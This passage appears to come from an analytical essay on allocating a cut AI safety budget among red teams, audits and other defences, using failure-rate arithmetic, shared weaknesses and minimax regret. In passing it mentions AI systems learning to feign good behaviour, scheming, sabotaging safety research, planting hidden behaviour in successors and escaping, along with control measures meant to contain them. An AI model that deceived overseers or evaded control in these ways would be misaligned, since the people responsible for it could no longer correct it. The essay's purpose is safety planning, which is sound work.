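The proportional cut does worst because the two units left with B provide no protection. Even a 1 per cent cut, if shared proportionally, would push B just below its floor and raise the share of missed faults from 12 to 30 per cent. Taking the same amount from A alone would raise that share only to 12.3 per cent.

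Spending four units on B multiplies the missed faults by 0.40, while spending four more units on A would multiply them by e^(−0.8), or 0.45. B is therefore worth keeping as long as the total is at least four units. When the total drops just below four, the developer should close B and give everything to A, and the share of missed faults rises from 40 to 45 per cent. B's own protection collapses at that point, but the developer loses only five percentage points overall because it can move the money.

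### What a stack of defences withstands

The example assumed that A and B fail independently, which makes extra layers look very powerful. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a formula for the number of attacks that a stack of independent defences can withstand. If each of n defences fails against an attack with probability p, and the defender accepts a probability L that at least one attack gets through, the number of attacks is

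N = ln(1 − L) / ln(1 − pⁿ) ≈ L/pⁿ.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn. Such an attacker has to beat each defence only once, and gets through the whole stack after an average of n(1 − p)/p failed attempts. The table compares two ways of saving money on a stack of four defences, with L set at 5 per cent.

| Stack | Independent attacks withstood | Failed attempts by an attacker who learns |
|---|---|---|
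| Four defences, each failing 10% of the time | 513 | 36 |
| Three defences, each failing 10% of the time | 51 | 27 |
| Four defences, each failing 20% of the time | 32 | 16 |

Closing one defence does less harm here than doubling the failure rate of all four. For independent attacks, a shared cut that multiplies the failure rate p of each of n defences by c does more harm than closing one defence when cⁿ is greater than 1/p. With four defences that each fail 10 per cent of the time, the shared cut is worse if it raises their failure rates above about 18 per cent. If it raises them only to 15 per cent, the stack withstands 101 attacks, and spreading the cut is better than closing a defence.

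Every stack is much weaker against attackers who learn, but a developer can still stop them by noticing their attempts. If monitoring catches 5 per cent of attempts, an attacker who needs 36 attempts has a 16 per cent chance of going undetected, and one who needs 16 has a 44 per cent chance.

In some models, the best division becomes extreme when attackers are strong. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses a defender who splits a budget between detecting attacks and preventing them. Above a certain level of attacker capability, the defender should spend nothing on detection. But detection in that model also contributes to the most extreme losses, and the more it contributes, the lower that level is. Red-teaming and audits have no obvious equivalent of this side effect, so the result is a weak reason to cut them.

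### When the layers share a weakness

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection from combining safety techniques depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If ten techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, that happens once in ten cases, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

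A small weakness shared by every defence is enough to remove most of the protection they provide together. Suppose 1 per cent of attacks get past all four defences in the first row of the table, perhaps because every defence relies on the same AI judge. Each defence still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, but the four together now withstand about five attacks instead of 513. Removing one of them would barely change that number, and adding a fifth with the same weakness wouldn't help either. Adding a defence without the weakness would double the number of attacks withstood, even if that defence failed half the time.

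Shared weaknesses can also reverse the decision in the worked example. If the weaker method finds no faults that the stronger one misses, the share missed by both is the share missed by the stronger one. Keeping B at four units and A at one then leaves 40 per cent of faults undetected, while giving everything to A leaves 37 per cent, so closing B becomes the better choice.

Dung and Mai compared seven training techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as AI systems learning early in training to feign good behaviour. By their judgement, training on human preferences is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and training on AI feedback is vulnerable to the same five and one more. A developer that adds AI-labelled comparisons to human ones therefore gets more data but little independent protection. A technique that alters a model's internal activations is vulnerable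 to only two of those five. They found that the techniques that are cheap to adopt share almost all their weaknesses, so a developer that chooses by price gains little protection from combining them. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out safety testing, so it doesn't show how much the weaknesses of a red team and an audit overlap, for example.

A developer can estimate that overlap by planting faults and counting how many both methods miss. If a red team misses 30 of 100 planted faults and an audit misses 40, they would have about 12 misses in common if their misses were independent. If they have 25 in common, the two methods have similar blind spots, and the developer loses less protection by closing one of them than it would if the misses were independent.

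### Cuts that reach every method at once

An earlier release date leaves every method with fewer days, and dropping one method doesn't give the others more. Methods that take a long time to set up, such as audits, lose the largest share of their working time. If the period before release shrinks from 20 working days to ten, a red team that needs two days to set up has eight left for testing, and auditors who need eight have two. If engineers also need the last five days for repairs, the red team has three useful days left and the auditors have none.

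An early release date can also give the methods a shared weakness. If all the testers must work on the same unfinished version of a model, none of them can find a fault that the last stage of training introduces. The multiplied figures would be far too optimistic for such a fault, however good each test was.

A developer can prepare for this by building audit tools and test sets before the model is finished, and by deciding in advance which method it will skip if the date moves. Otherwise the deadline tends to produce the result in the bottom row of the table, where every defence is kept but weakened.

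*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a more general reason to spend early. Gan models a company that divides its compute among customers, research on more capable models and safety research, during a period of very rapid AI progress. Safety knowledge reduces all later risk, so a unit of compute spent on it early protects for longer. In one scenario, taking compute from customers and spending more of it at the start reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, though these figures rest on assumed risks. The argument also applies better to reusable work, such as tools and training data, than to a red team's test of a particular model, which can't begin until that model exists.

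### What if the curves are only guesses?

Few developers know their curves well enough to use these rules with confidence. In the worked example, keeping B at exactly four units is best only if the developer is at least 92 per cent sure that four units are enough. If the floor is 4.5 units, that choice leaves 82 per cent of faults undetected.

A developer can choose under this kind of uncertainty by using minimax regret, which Gan uses to compare fixed rules for dividing compute. For every situation it considers plausible, the developer works out how far each option falls short of the best one. It then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table gives the share of faults that both methods miss.

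| Units to A and B | Floor at 4 | Floor at 4.5 | Floor at 4, same blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 5 and 0 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 and 4 | 33% | 82% | 40% |
| 0.5 and 4.5 | 36% | 36% | 40% |

Keeping B at exactly four units could be 46 percentage points worse than the best choice. Closing B, or keeping it with a margin of half a unit, is never more than about four points worse. So the developer can make a reasonable decision without knowing the exact floor, as long as it avoids the proportional cut and doesn't fund B right at the estimated floor.

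The team that runs a method usually knows the most about its floor, but also has a reason to overstate it. If B's true floor is three units but its team says four, the developer misses 33 per cent of faults when it could have missed 27. Overstating the floor can also harm the team, because if the stated floor is above about 4.6 units, the developer does better to close B.

Developers can check such claims by trying smaller budgets, but luck can make a floor look lower than it is. Verma and colleagues search for an unknown threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. An incident shows that spending was too low, but a quiet period is weaker evidence that it was high enough. If an underfunded method lets through an incident in 10 per cent of months, the chance of seeing none falls below 5 per cent only after 29 months. Planting faults gives an answer much faster. Someone outside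 the team should plant them and watch the trial, because a team that wants to keep its budget could make a poor effort at the lower level.

The remaining objection to closing a team is that its skills are lost and may take years to rebuild. The developer could keep a few of B's specialists during the cut, though too few to find any faults. If that takes half a unit from A, the share of missed faults rises from 37 to 41 per cent while the cut lasts. Once the budget returns to ten units, having B available at once reduces the share from 13.5 to 12 per cent. On these figures, keeping the specialists reduces missed faults overall only if rebuilding B would take more than two and a half times as long as the cut lasts. The case for keeping them is far stronger if B finds faults that no amount of spending on A would reveal. Moving the specialists to another safety team may preserve their skills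 at a lower cost.

### Proposals for very small budgets

Several AI safety researchers have suggested what to do when money, time or support is limited. They rank spending by how serious the threat is and how much cooperation a measure needs. They don't use curves showing how each method's protection declines as its budget is cut.

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) imagines ten worried employees at a company that otherwise pays little attention to the danger of AI systems with harmful goals. They might have 3 per cent of the company's compute. Their measures must use few resources and must not make colleagues' work harder, or the company will undo them. By that standard, tests the ten can run by themselves rank above changes to the main training run, which need other teams' agreement. One commenter thought that 0.3 per cent of compute was more realistic, and that almost every useful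 measure would affect other people's work, except possibly monitoring that reviews the company's internal use of AI after the fact.

*Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* (2026) summarises a plan by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a better-supported case, which they call Plan C. In it, a responsible company leads its rivals by one to 12 months and will spend some of that lead on safety. The roadmap's priorities, in order, are to prevent AI systems from planting hidden behaviour in their successors, sabotaging safety research, gaining political influence, and escaping.

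The roadmap also considers closing a whole layer: control, the measures that limit the harm an AI system can do even if it has bad goals. The company could stop this work early and spend the savings on making later systems trustworthy enough to take over safety work. Greenblatt and Larsen think this could make sense if the systems are unlikely to be scheming at that stage and the savings would achieve a lot elsewhere. The reasoning is the same as for closing B, except that the harm from a wrong guess about scheming could be impossible to reverse.

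A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes a plan called "bumpers" for developers who can't wait for a deep understanding of their models. The plan depends on harmful goals being detectable, which would favour red-teaming and audits when money is short. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* objects to plans that need many things to go right. It counts eight conditions in a plan Google published in 2025, and the plan could fail if any one of them didn't hold. If each condition independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43 per cent of the time. Three independent approaches, each with a 43 per cent chance of success, would give an 81 per cent chance that at least one worked.

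Floors limit how far a developer can follow this advice. If each of the three approaches needs at least two units to work and the developer has five, it can fund only two approaches, which gives a 68 per cent chance that at least one works. Dividing the five units equally among all three would leave each below its floor.
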